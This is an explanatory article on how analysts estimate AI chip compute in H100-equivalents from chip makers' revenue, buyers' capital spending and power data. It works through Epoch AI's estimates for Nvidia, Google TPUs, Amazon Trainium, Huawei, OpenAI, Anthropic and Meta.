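# Cross-checking estimates of AI compute with spending and power data

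## What an estimate of AI compute counts

AI compute is the computing capacity of chips built for artificial intelligence. Most of these chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google and Amazon also design their own, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. Developers use the chips to train AI models and then to run the finished models for customers (inference). Nobody publishes a full count of who has how many chips, so analysts estimate it from chip makers' revenue, the spending of companies that buy or rent chips, and the electric power the chips draw. Each method has its own weaknesses, so analysts check the results against one another.

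*AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had AI compute equivalent to 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. This is the central estimate, the figure Epoch AI's analysts consider most likely. They give a 90% chance that the true value lies between 1.25 million and 2.19 million (the 90% interval).

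The range is wide partly because OpenAI rents its chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, so it has no large chip purchases of its own for outsiders to look up. It has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts of power, but not in chips. Nvidia states in its annual report for the fiscal year ending January 2026 that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of revenue through cloud services, but it doesn't name the company or give the amount. Epoch thinks the company is very likely OpenAI.

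Forecasters want the number because chips limit how large a model a developer can train, how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve. Epoch AI's *epoch impact report 2025* summarises Epoch's forecast of AI in 2030, which Google DeepMind commissioned. The forecast extrapolated trends in compute, power and data, then derived performance in fields such as software engineering and molecular biology. An error in the starting figure carries through such a projection. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. For a stock growing at that pace, a starting figure that is wrong by a factor of two makes the projection about nine months early or late. The number is also useful to governments. Aqib Zakaria argues in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that without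 a credible estimate, judgements about whether US export controls on chips work rest on hunches.

### Sold, owned, operational, used

The troublesome word in the question about OpenAI is "had". Four different quantities can stand behind it.

Sold chips are those that a maker has delivered, ready for installation. Makers such as Nvidia book revenue at delivery, and the recipient may be a firm that assembles servers, so a sold chip can still be in a warehouse or on a lorry. The world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 counts sold chips. It comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers the five largest designers and doesn't subtract chips that owners have since retired. Epoch expects this to make little difference, because recent deliveries are much larger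 than old ones.

Owned chips belong to a given company, regardless of who runs programs on them. Operational chips are installed, powered and available for work. Epoch assumes that the deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale and its operation, is between half a quarter and two quarters. Used compute is the operational capacity available to a developer for research and inference, whether the chips belong to the developer, its parent company or a company that rents them out. A rented chip that idles overnight still counts as used, since Epoch does not model how busy the chips are.

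These counts can differ widely even for one company on one date. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates, Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents, about three-quarters of them in TPUs. About 69% of that total, or 3.42 million, was operational. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had use of about 46% of the operational fleet, or 1.58 million, and the rest went to cloud customers and Google's other products. A writer who quotes 4.98 million as the compute behind Google's frontier models therefore overstates it by a factor of about three, even if the chip count is correct.

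OpenAI, by contrast, used 1.74 million H100-equivalents but owned almost none of them. Adding a list of owners to a list of users therefore counts this capacity twice, once under the cloud company and once under the developer. SpaceX's two Colossus data-centre sites near Memphis, for example, hold around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but in May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which holds about 280,000. That leaves roughly 1.1 million for SpaceX's own laboratory, and somewhat less if Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 is already running.

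It is not always clear which compute a company has "used". Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. This capacity may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and Epoch probably leaves it out of its figure. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude in much the same way, but Anthropic pays for the chips, so Epoch includes that capacity, which was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. These choices follow each company's accounts and are reasonable, but they mean that the published totals for OpenAI and Anthropic cover slightly different kinds of capacity, a difference that better data on chips would not remove.

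### A stock of chips and a total of operations

People also say "compute" when they mean the arithmetic that went into training one model. The unit there is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* cites an estimate of 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4. For xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates about 5×10²⁶. These are totals, like the litres that have passed through a pipe. A stock of chips has a rate, in operations per second, like the width of the pipe. (The abbreviations do not help: FLOP is usually the total and FLOPS the rate.)

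The number of operations a stock of chips can perform depends on how long it runs. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 5×10²⁶ operations would take one chip about 8,000 years, or 100,000 chips 29 days. Real runs take longer because no chip works at its peak throughout. A developer can reach the same total with half the chips in twice the time, so a large total does not imply a large stock. From here on, "AI compute" means the stock unless the text mentions operations.

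### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much for a plain count to say anything useful. Epoch converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e), taking as its reference the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, has a peak of about 5,000 trillion operations per second, equivalent to about 2.53 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak of 1,299 trillion, or 0.66 H100e. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 held 200,000 chips from the H100's generation, Hopper, and 30,000 Blackwell chips. Its total was 200,000 × 1 + 30,000 × 2.53, or about 276,000 H100e.

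"8-bit" refers to how much memory each number takes up. Fewer bits mean less precision and more speed. Epoch AI picked 8 because developers now widely use that format for inference, and the major laboratories also use it for training. The choice has little effect on the ratios between chips, because halving the bits roughly doubles the peak on most of them. Data sheets can cause a larger error. Chip makers often quote a peak "with sparsity", which assumes that the chip can skip multiplications by zero. For the H100 at 8 bits, that figure is 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice the dense figure of 1,979 trillion. Construction Physics notes that training can hardly use sparsity, and that inference can use it only after an extra step of preparing the model. Dividing a new chip's sparse figure by the H100's dense figure gives a ratio twice as large as it should be. The H100's sparse peak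 at 16 bits is also 1,979 trillion, so that number alone doesn't show that a figure is dense.

Rental prices offer a rough check on how well the ratio of two chips' specified peak performance tracks their relative value. Epoch AI cites August 2025 survey prices from the research firm SemiAnalysis of $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200. The ratio of these prices is 2.54, almost exactly the ratio of the chips' H100e values. But an H200 cost $1.60 an hour, 23% more than an H100, even though it has the same peak performance and so counts as 1.00 H100e. Customers paid more chiefly for its larger and faster memory, which H100e doesn't measure.

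For some work, memory matters more than arithmetic. Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the peak 8-bit capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6 times over the year to the second quarter of 2026, while their capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times. Epoch measures agentic capacity with its Inference Performance Index, an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, each request in the index's workload carries a stored context of 262,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and adds about 1,000 new ones. Holding and moving that much context takes memory, memory bandwidth and fast links between chips. A GB300, Nvidia's successor to the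 GB200, counts as eight H200s on this index but only about two and a half by peak operations. Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's peak capacity in mid-2026 and 73% of its capacity for agentic inference.

The 4.6 figure is also modelled, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, and the index does not account for the maturity of a chip's software. When Epoch tested the index on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. Even if every Blackwell chip fell short by half and every older chip performed as predicted, roughly the worst case consistent with this test, growth would still be at least 2.9 times. The direction of the finding therefore probably holds, but by a much smaller margin than in the headline result.

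H100e is still suitable for comparing two estimates of the same fleet, because both use the same conversion. But the two estimates can agree exactly in H100e and both be a poor guide to how many AI agents the fleet could run.

### Two identities

Nearly every estimate of a stock of chips comes down to one of two divisions:

chips = money spent on chips ÷ price per chip

chips = IT power ÷ power per installed chip

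Both equations hold by definition when price and power are averages, so errors come only from the inputs. Most come from using a slightly different quantity in place of the right one.

Estimates based on spending usually use capital expenditure (capex), the amount a company spends in a period on long-lived assets, as a substitute for spending on chips. Companies report capex, but it covers servers, buildings and land as well as chips, so dividing all of it by the price of a bare chip gives far too many chips. The price of performance also changes unevenly. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, but there was almost no gain until the middle of 2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. The error from using a year-old price can therefore be small or large, depending on the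 year.

For developers that rent chips, the calculation uses the price per chip-hour and the 8,760 hours in a year. Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour costs about $350 million a year. The spending figure has to be a run rate, which is spending at one moment expressed as an amount per year. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Because its spending was rising throughout, its run rate at the end of 2024 was higher than that year's total, and Epoch AI estimates it at about $3.6 billion a year. Using the 2024 total instead would miss nearly a third of the chips Anthropic had at the end of that year.

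IT power is the peak electric power of the computing equipment alone. Facility power is the peak for the whole data centre, including cooling and electrical losses. Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is never below 1 and for which Epoch AI uses a range of 1.1 to 1.7. At a PUE of 1.25, a site that draws 100 megawatts has 80 megawatts of IT power, so an analyst who treats all 100 as IT power overestimates the number of chips by 25%. The analyst gets that number by dividing IT power by the power per chip, which has to include each chip's share of processors, networking and other equipment as well as the chip's own power from the data sheet. Epoch AI estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice the combined rated power of its chips.

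The amount of compute that a given amount of power can run also depends on the kind of chip. In Epoch's models, an installed H100 uses 1,453 watts of IT power and a GB200 uses 2,090. A hundred megawatts can therefore run about 69,000 H100s, or about 48,000 GB200s, which provide 121,000 H100e of compute. If we don't know which of these chips a data center uses, an estimate of its compute based on power alone could be off by a factor of 1.8.

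### What a second route is for

An analyst can use a second estimation method for one of three purposes, and published estimates do not always make clear which.

Spending or power data can replace the central estimate. Epoch had no figure for Anthropic's power at the end of 2024, so it divided the run rate above by a rental price of about $1.95 per H100e-hour and arrived at 209,000 H100e. For the end of 2025, it used a power figure from a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI had given its investors. The two estimates therefore rest on different methods, and the spending data can't be used to cross-check the 2024 estimate because that estimate is based on it alone.

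Counting chips at known sites can set a lower bound on an estimate. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic under the name Project Rainier, and Epoch AI estimates that it held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. A second site in Mississippi brings the total for Anthropic to between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e. Epoch calls this consistent with its central estimate for Anthropic of 1.19 million, but it is equally consistent with 850,000 and 1.7 million, the two ends of the 90% interval. This lower bound would have shown that an estimate of 300,000 was too low, but it does very little to narrow the range that Epoch considered likely.

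A second figure can also test an estimate if it measures the same quantity on the same date and could have come out differently. OpenAI's cloud bill implies 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, while its power implies 1.74 million. Epoch kept the power figure as its central estimate and used the bill only as a check. ChinaTalk arranged a stricter test for China. Zakaria counted chips while his colleague Nick Corvino worked out how much compute the country's AI services would need, and neither saw the other's number until both had finished. Both came to roughly 2.8 million H100e. Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk that they might both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. His figure assumes that 20% of China's chips are in use at any given moment, and changing that assumption by one percentage point moves the result by about 186,000 H100e.

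## Counting chips from the makers' revenue

The central estimate of the world's AI compute usually comes from chip sellers' data. A handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, and the largest, Nvidia, supplies over 60% of the compute and publishes its revenue every quarter. Dividing that revenue by an average chip price gives an estimate of the number of chips sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its database of chip sales, sets out the calculation.

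### From Nvidia's accounts to H100-equivalents

Nvidia's fiscal 2025 ran from late January 2024 to late January 2025. Its data-centre division, which excludes gaming and car chips, had revenue of $115.3 billion that year. Nvidia reports $102.3 billion of this as compute revenue and the rest as networking, meaning the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips to one another.

Compute revenue still includes some software and cloud services, about $2 billion in 2024. Epoch assumes hardware makes up 95% to 99% of the total. At 97%, hardware revenue would be $99.2 billion.

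The next step is to split this sum by type of chip, because the types differ greatly in price and speed. Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown, but its executives say a good deal about it when presenting quarterly results. Three products matter for fiscal 2025. Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) made up most sales, and Epoch counts them together because Nvidia never separated them. The H20 is a much slower Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export controls. China brought in about 13% of revenue, or $12.9 billion. Blackwell chips started shipping late in the year and brought in $11 billion in the last quarter, according to Nvidia. That leaves $75.3 billion for the H100 and H200.

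Dividing each sum by Epoch's average price for the chip, then multiplying by its H100e value, gives the following:

| | Hopper | H20 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $75.3 billion | $12.9 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Average price | $28,200 | $12,200 | $37,000 |
| Chips | 2.67 million | 1.06 million | 0.30 million |
| H100e per chip | 1.00 | 0.15 | 2.53 |
| Total H100e | 2.67 million | 0.16 million | 0.75 million |

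The total is about 3.6 million H100e. This calculation simplifies Epoch AI's model, which works quarter by quarter and uses a range for each uncertain input. For calendar 2024, Epoch estimates 2.67 million Hoppers, 0.96 million H20s and 0.20 million Blackwells, or 3.3 million H100e. Most of the difference comes from the Blackwells Nvidia sold in January 2025, which fall in the fiscal year but not the calendar year. To convert between the two calendars, Epoch assumes sales are constant within each fiscal quarter, which dates chips slightly too early when sales are rising.

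An analyst can have the right revenue and the right prices and still get the compute wrong by assigning too much of the revenue to one generation. A million dollars of revenue corresponds to about 12 H100e if it came from H20s, 35 if from Hoppers and 68 if from Blackwells. In this example, the H20 accounts for about a quarter of the chips but only 4% of the compute.

### Finding the price

Nvidia has no public price list for these chips. The last flagship AI product with an official list price may have been a server from 2020. Epoch AI therefore collected figures from CNBC, the *Financial Times*, SemiAnalysis, the bank HSBC and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and added a production-cost estimate of its own. They don't all price the same thing:

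| Chip | Evidence | What the price covers | Dollars per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | SemiAnalysis, May 2023 | The chips in an eight-GPU server | 24,000 |
| H100 | SemiAnalysis, May 2023 | The whole server | 34,000 |
| H100 | Analysts cited by CNBC, March 2024 | Unclear | 25,000–40,000 |
| H100 | SemiAnalysis in the *Financial Times*, September 2024 | The chip, after a price cut | 20,000–23,000 |
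| H100 | SemiAnalysis, 2025 | The whole server, for the largest cloud companies | 23,700 |
| H100 | Public price listings | The whole server | about 35,000 |
| B200 | Huang, March 2024 | The chip | 30,000–40,000 |
| B200 | Production cost plus margin | The chip | 25,000–32,000 |
| GB200 | HSBC | A module with two GPUs | 30,000–35,000 |
| GB200 | HSBC | A rack with 72 GPUs | 36,000 |
| GB200 | SemiAnalysis | A rack with 72 GPUs | 44,000–49,000 |

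Price figures for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, so chip counts derived from revenue would also differ by a factor of two. Some of the spread arises because the prices cover different things and come from different dates. Most prices reported in 2024 and 2025 for the bare H100 are in the low to mid $20,000s. Prices in 2023, when buyers faced a shortage, are less certain.

The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, which adds about $1,000 to the cost of making it. If Nvidia applied its usual margin to that extra cost, the H200 would sell for about $4,000 more than the H100. At least one analyst expected H200s to make up the majority of Hopper sales from mid-2024, so the average Hopper price may have been noticeably higher than the H100 prices reported in the press. Epoch uses price ranges of $27,000 to $35,000 for Hoppers sold in 2023, $25,000 to $32,000 for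 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025.

The production-cost method works from the other end. Gross margin is the share of the sale price that remains after the cost of making the product, so:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. At a gross margin of 75% the price would be $25,600, and at 80% it would be $32,000. Five more points of margin raise the price by a quarter because the price is the cost divided by one minus the margin, and that divisor is small when the margin is high. Nvidia publishes a margin for the company but not for individual chips, so Epoch considers this method less credible than reported prices.

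### Why a server price is not a chip price

A server also contains ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and network parts. In one breakdown, an eight-GPU H100 server costs 38% more than the eight GPUs alone. The server price (less networking) would be the right divisor if Nvidia sold every chip inside a complete server, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most servers and receive the money for the additional parts. According to a 2023 article that Epoch cites, servers packaged by Nvidia made up about 20% of its data-centre revenue, which would mean that parts other than GPUs brought in less than 10%.

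The divisor should therefore be Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU shipped, which lies somewhere between the price of a bare chip and the price per GPU of a full server. Dividing the Hopper revenue in the fiscal 2025 example by a server price of $35,000 per GPU would give 2.15 million chips instead of 2.67 million, about a fifth too few.

Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72 GPUs that Nvidia calls the NVL72, so the servers are harder to ignore. Epoch starts from the rack prices and subtracts networking, which Nvidia books separately. Networking was 18% of data-centre revenue in the quarter Epoch examined, and Epoch treats that as a rough upper limit on networking's share of a rack's price. The result is $35,000 to $40,000 per GPU. Epoch widens this to $33,000 to $42,000, and admits that doing so is "somewhat unprincipled". For the newer GB300 it adds 10% to 20%, which gives $38,000 to $49,000.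 Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU for its GB300 racks, but it buys far fewer than the big cloud companies do.

### The test against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025, Huang provided a rare check on these estimates when he said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. His Blackwell figure counted dies, the separate pieces of silicon, and each Blackwell GPU contains two, so it equals 3 million GPUs as usually counted.

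Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. The Hopper figure is 7.5% too high and the Blackwell figure is 15% too low. These errors nearly cancel in the total, which is 6.84 million chips against Nvidia's 7 million. They cancel less in H100e, because each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100e. The model's total is then 10.7 million, which is 7 or 8% below the 11.6 million from Nvidia's counts. This is a good result for an estimate built from revenue and press reports, although Epoch had raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to the disclosure.

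The Blackwell gap is too large for rounding to explain. The model's figure corresponds to about 5.1 million dies, and the chief executive of a listed company would be unlikely to round that up to 6 million. The gap also exceeds Epoch AI's stated uncertainty. Epoch publishes a 90% interval for each chip in each quarter, and even if every Blackwell figure were at the top of its interval, the total would be 2.97 million chips, or 5.94 million dies. So either the intervals were too narrow or at least one input was further off than Epoch thought likely.

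Epoch AI offers three explanations for the missing Blackwells. First, it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Moving enough revenue to bring Hopper down to 4 million chips would add roughly 220,000 Blackwells, about half of what is missing. Second, its Blackwell prices may be too high. To reach 3 million chips by price alone, the average would have to fall from about $39,000 to $33,000, which is the bottom of Epoch's range for the GB200 and below its range for the GB300. Third, Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than Epoch assumes. That would raise the number of chips but lower the compute per chip, so the shortfall in H100e would be smaller than it looks. A mixture of the three seems most likely to fit all the numbers, since no single assumption would have to change very much.

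Huang also gave Hopper's total revenue as $100 billion, which is $25,000 for each of the 4 million chips. But Epoch gets about $126 billion by adding up the compute revenue it assigns to Hopper. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, too many to round to 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would be 4.2 million, which fits Huang's count, but the price is $5,000 higher than his figures imply.

Loose rounding of the $100 billion could account for some of the difference. So could server parts, though these arguably belong in Huang's total as well. Epoch also ignores the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU, so it counts any L40 revenue as Hopper revenue. Nvidia would have needed about $20 billion of L40 sales to close the gap, but one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. Software revenue may be higher than the 1% to 4% that Epoch allows, but $26 billion of it seems unlikely.

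The $26 billion can't be moved from Hopper to Blackwell, although that would solve both problems by adding about 660,000 chips and bringing the Blackwell total to 3.2 million. The model has Nvidia selling about $37 billion of Hoppers after Blackwell went on sale in late 2024, and some 70% of these would have to be Blackwells instead. Nvidia's quarterly comments on the split are too specific to allow an error of that size. Epoch leaves the discrepancy unresolved. The unit counts are the better test in any case, because they don't depend on which server parts Huang included in the revenue.

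### Google's chips, through Broadcom

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it has, and until 2026 it didn't sell them to others, so it has no TPU sales revenue from which to estimate the number. Google pays Broadcom, a chip company, to turn its designs into finished products and order them from the manufacturer TSMC. Broadcom publishes its revenue from AI chips, and Epoch uses this as a record of what Google spent.

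Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. Its executives said custom processors, as opposed to networking chips, were about 65% of this, or $13 billion. Analysts attribute roughly 90% of the custom processors to Google, or about $12 billion. Epoch compares this with the year before, when Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion on TPUs. If that spending grew as fast as Google's capex, by about 75%, it would have reached $12 billion to $13 billion.

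Epoch estimates the price from a bill of materials, a list of a chip's parts with the cost of each. It adds up the costs of the silicon, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and smaller items such as power delivery and testing, then applies the same margin formula as for the B200. Broadcom's executives have only hinted at the margin, and Epoch uses about 60%, with a range of 50% to 65%. The TPU v7, which Google released in November 2025, costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make, which implies a price of $9,800 to $14,700 with a median of $12,000. Two outside reports put the price at $12,000 and $13,000. A third put it at $8,000, and at that price the same revenue would have bought 50% more v7s than at Epoch's median.

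It is also uncertain which TPUs Broadcom was making. At Epoch's prices, a million dollars bought about 225 H100e of the v6e, a low-cost model, but only 77 of the v5p, an older model for training. Google discloses little about the mix of models, and Epoch relies heavily on conversations with experts. TPUs also cost much less per unit of peak performance than Nvidia's chips, so a billion-dollar error in Google's spending changes the estimated world total about three times as much as the same error in spending on Blackwell.

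TPUs are becoming a more important part of the estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer models are faster. Broadcom's AI chip revenue in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 was $16.7 billion, 221% more than a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Broadcom has also agreed to sell TPUs to customers such as Anthropic, so analysts can no longer treat every TPU as Google's.

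### Amazon and Huawei

Amazon's Trainium chips have no comparable revenue figure. Amazon designs them largely in-house and does not report what it spends on them or what it earns each quarter from renting them out. When Epoch AI launched the database, it said it was least confident in its Trainium estimates, and its doubts later proved justified.

Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. It used satellite images and company statements about the Project Rainier campuses, which held about a million of the chips, and then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips that was. Epoch was "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million, according to a note in the edition of 28 January 2026. On 5 February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", which meant the first estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8.

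Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number, though "landed" could mean either delivered or running. It has also published the estimate its method gives with more careful ranges, which is 1.9 million with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's number falls just inside that interval. The error came mainly from guessing two shares, Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips and Anthropic's share of Amazon's, because dividing by two uncertain fractions widens the range quickly. The error had a modest effect on the world total. The 1.1 million chips that turned out not to exist would have been about 0.7 million H100e, or 5% of the 15 million that Epoch reported that January.

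Epoch has no revenue model for Huawei's Ascend chips and instead combines other analysts' estimates, which disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C. Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 chips in all, but it may have been counting only those made entirely within China. Epoch sides mostly with SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and arrives at 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's numbers, converted at Epoch's own rates, come to about 390,000 H100e, well below its lower end.

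Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that Epoch has since added, is unusual because its annual report states how many chips it sold. Epoch subtracts the small chips meant for other devices and gets about 110,000 AI chips for 2025. It can then divide revenue by the number of chips to get the price, instead of assuming a price to estimate the number. But at 0.26 H100e each, the chips total less than 30,000 H100e.

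### The world total

Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers it covers have sold a total of about 20 million H100e, over 10 million of it in 2025. The latest dated figure for global AI computing capacity is 20.2 million H100e on 31 March 2026, from Epoch's June 2026 analysis *Largest AI Data Center*. These totals leave out chips designed by Microsoft, Meta, Intel, and start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch thinks the missing chips are likely less than 10% of the world's stock, based partly on what it calls limited research and partly on the reasoning that it would have heard about a larger rival.

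Epoch AI has published two growth rates for the compute sold each quarter. In January 2026 it reported growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. In October 2026 it reported growth of 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is the nine-month doubling mentioned earlier. The two rates are compatible because the earlier one comes from a single trend that includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold as Nvidia brought out the H100. Epoch AI has since measured that surge separately. The later rate is the better choice for a projection that starts today.

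If computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the 20.2 million H100e in March 2026 would have become about 32 million by the end of September. This extrapolation could be somewhat high, because Epoch sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024. Those signs are not statistically significant, however, and may only reflect a pause between chip generations, since by the end of July Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell.

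## Counting chips from what a buyer spends

Chip makers' revenue gives a world total but doesn't show which companies ended up with the chips, so analysts turn to the buyers' accounts. A company that buys chips records the cost as part of its capex, and a company that rents them pays a cloud bill.

### From capital expenditure to chips

For a company that buys its chips, the formula is:

chips = capex × share of capex spent on AI chips ÷ price per chip

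Meta spent about $72 billion on capex in 2025. It doesn't publish the share that went on chips, but this can be estimated from Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's AI chips assign Meta about 13% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year. *SEC EDGAR Primary-Source Figures* (pq-cybarg, 2026), a compilation of numbers from company filings, lists Nvidia's total revenue as $215.9 billion in the fiscal year to 25 January 2026. If data-centre products brought in 88% of that, as they typically did in 2024, they earned about $190 billion, and Meta's 13% was about $25 billion. Subtracting 18% for networking leaves roughly $20 billion for chips, or 28% of Meta's capex. At $39,000 each, the average Blackwell price in Epoch's model, Meta bought about 520,000 chips, or 1.3 million H100e.

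The true figure is probably a little lower than 1.3 million, because some of the money went to Hopper chips, which provide less compute per dollar. In Epoch's full model, Meta's Nvidia fleet grew by 1.24 million H100e during 2025, from 603,000 to 1.84 million. That increase can't be used to check the 1.3 million estimate, because both depend on the same 13% figure.

The table keeps Meta's capex and the price fixed and changes only the share:

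| Share of capex spent on chips | Spending on chips | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $14.4 billion | 370,000 | 0.93 million |
| 28% | $20.2 billion | 520,000 | 1.31 million |
| 35% | $25.2 billion | 650,000 | 1.63 million |
| 45% | $32.4 billion | 830,000 | 2.10 million |
| 100% | $72.0 billion | 1,850,000 | 4.67 million |

Each percentage point adds about 47,000 H100e to the estimate. The last row shows the result if an analyst forgets to apply the share. That result is twice Epoch's estimate of the compute Meta owned at the end of 2025 from all its years of buying, including chips from AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival.

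### What else is in capex

An analyst without an estimate of Meta's payments to Nvidia could try to work out Nvidia's share of Meta's spending from the costs of a data centre. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), a forum post, breaks down the cost of a new one-gigawatt site with Nvidia chips. Buildings, cooling and power equipment cost $10 billion to $15 billion, and servers, networking and labour cost $30 billion to $35 billion. Servers, networking and labour therefore make up 67% to 78% of the total.

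Chips are only part of that hardware. In its notes on the cost of GPU clusters, Epoch AI multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 to get the price of the servers, and by a further 1.23 to cover the networking between servers. Chips then make up about half the hardware cost, and between 33% and 39% of the cost of the whole site. The other parts of the cheaper server from the previous section add only 38% to the price of the GPUs, which raises the chips' share of the site cost to between 39% and 46%. So even a company that builds only AI data centres spends less than half its capex on chips. Meta's share is lower, at 28%, which makes sense because Meta also pays for AMD chips and non-AI projects.

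Press reports often leave out which of these costs a figure covers. According to *Musings*, the same one-gigawatt site could appear in the news as $10 billion (the buildings), $30 billion (the computing hardware), $45 billion (both) or $60 billion (a five-year contract to rent it). The site holds about 400,000 chips, but dividing the four sums by $39,000 gives estimates from 260,000 to 1.5 million.

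The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for a site in Abilene, Texas. That is $100,000 per chip, but a GB200 rack with its networking typically costs less than $50,000 per chip. Epoch suspects that the $40 billion covers either a larger project or equipment besides the computers. The second explanation fits well, since *Musings* puts the cost of a complete site of that size at $40 billion to $50 billion.

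Leases distort comparisons of capex between companies. Oracle rents its data-centre buildings, so the "vast majority" of its capex goes on computing equipment. Its capex was about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, half as much as Meta's. Based on capex alone, Oracle would have accounted for 6% of Nvidia's sales, but Epoch raised this estimate to between 7% and 8% to allow for the leases. If the share was 7.5%, Oracle paid Nvidia about 41% of its capex, compared with 34% for Meta. Both percentages include spending on networking.

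Companies also define capex differently when they announce results. Some include finance leases, which are long leases that accounting rules treat much like purchases, and others don't. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* instead adds up cash spending and new finance leases from each company's regulatory filings. An analyst who compares announced figures without doing this may mistake a difference in bookkeeping for a difference in chip buying.

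Chip purchases are easier to estimate when a company reports its AI spending separately, as SpaceX does but few others do. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, reported that AI accounted for $16.4 billion of the company's $19.6 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026. If chips made up 33% to 46% of the AI capex, and SpaceX paid about $43,500 for each GB300 (the middle of Epoch's price range), it bought between 120,000 and 170,000 chips that quarter, or 310,000 to 440,000 H100e.

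This estimate can be compared with Epoch's forecast that Colossus 2 will grow from about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026 to 1.8 million by early 2027, an increase of between 230,000 and 350,000 a quarter. The ranges overlap, which is about as close as one could expect them to agree given that the estimate uses a single quarter's spending and a cost breakdown taken from other sites.

Capex also pays for chips that aren't running yet. Epoch estimates that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025 but owned 852,000, because it had bought chips for buildings that were due to get power in early 2026. The gap was wider for Meta, with only about 74% of its owned compute operational. An analyst has to subtract the chips that aren't running from a capex estimate before comparing it with a power estimate.

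### Testing who bought Nvidia's chips

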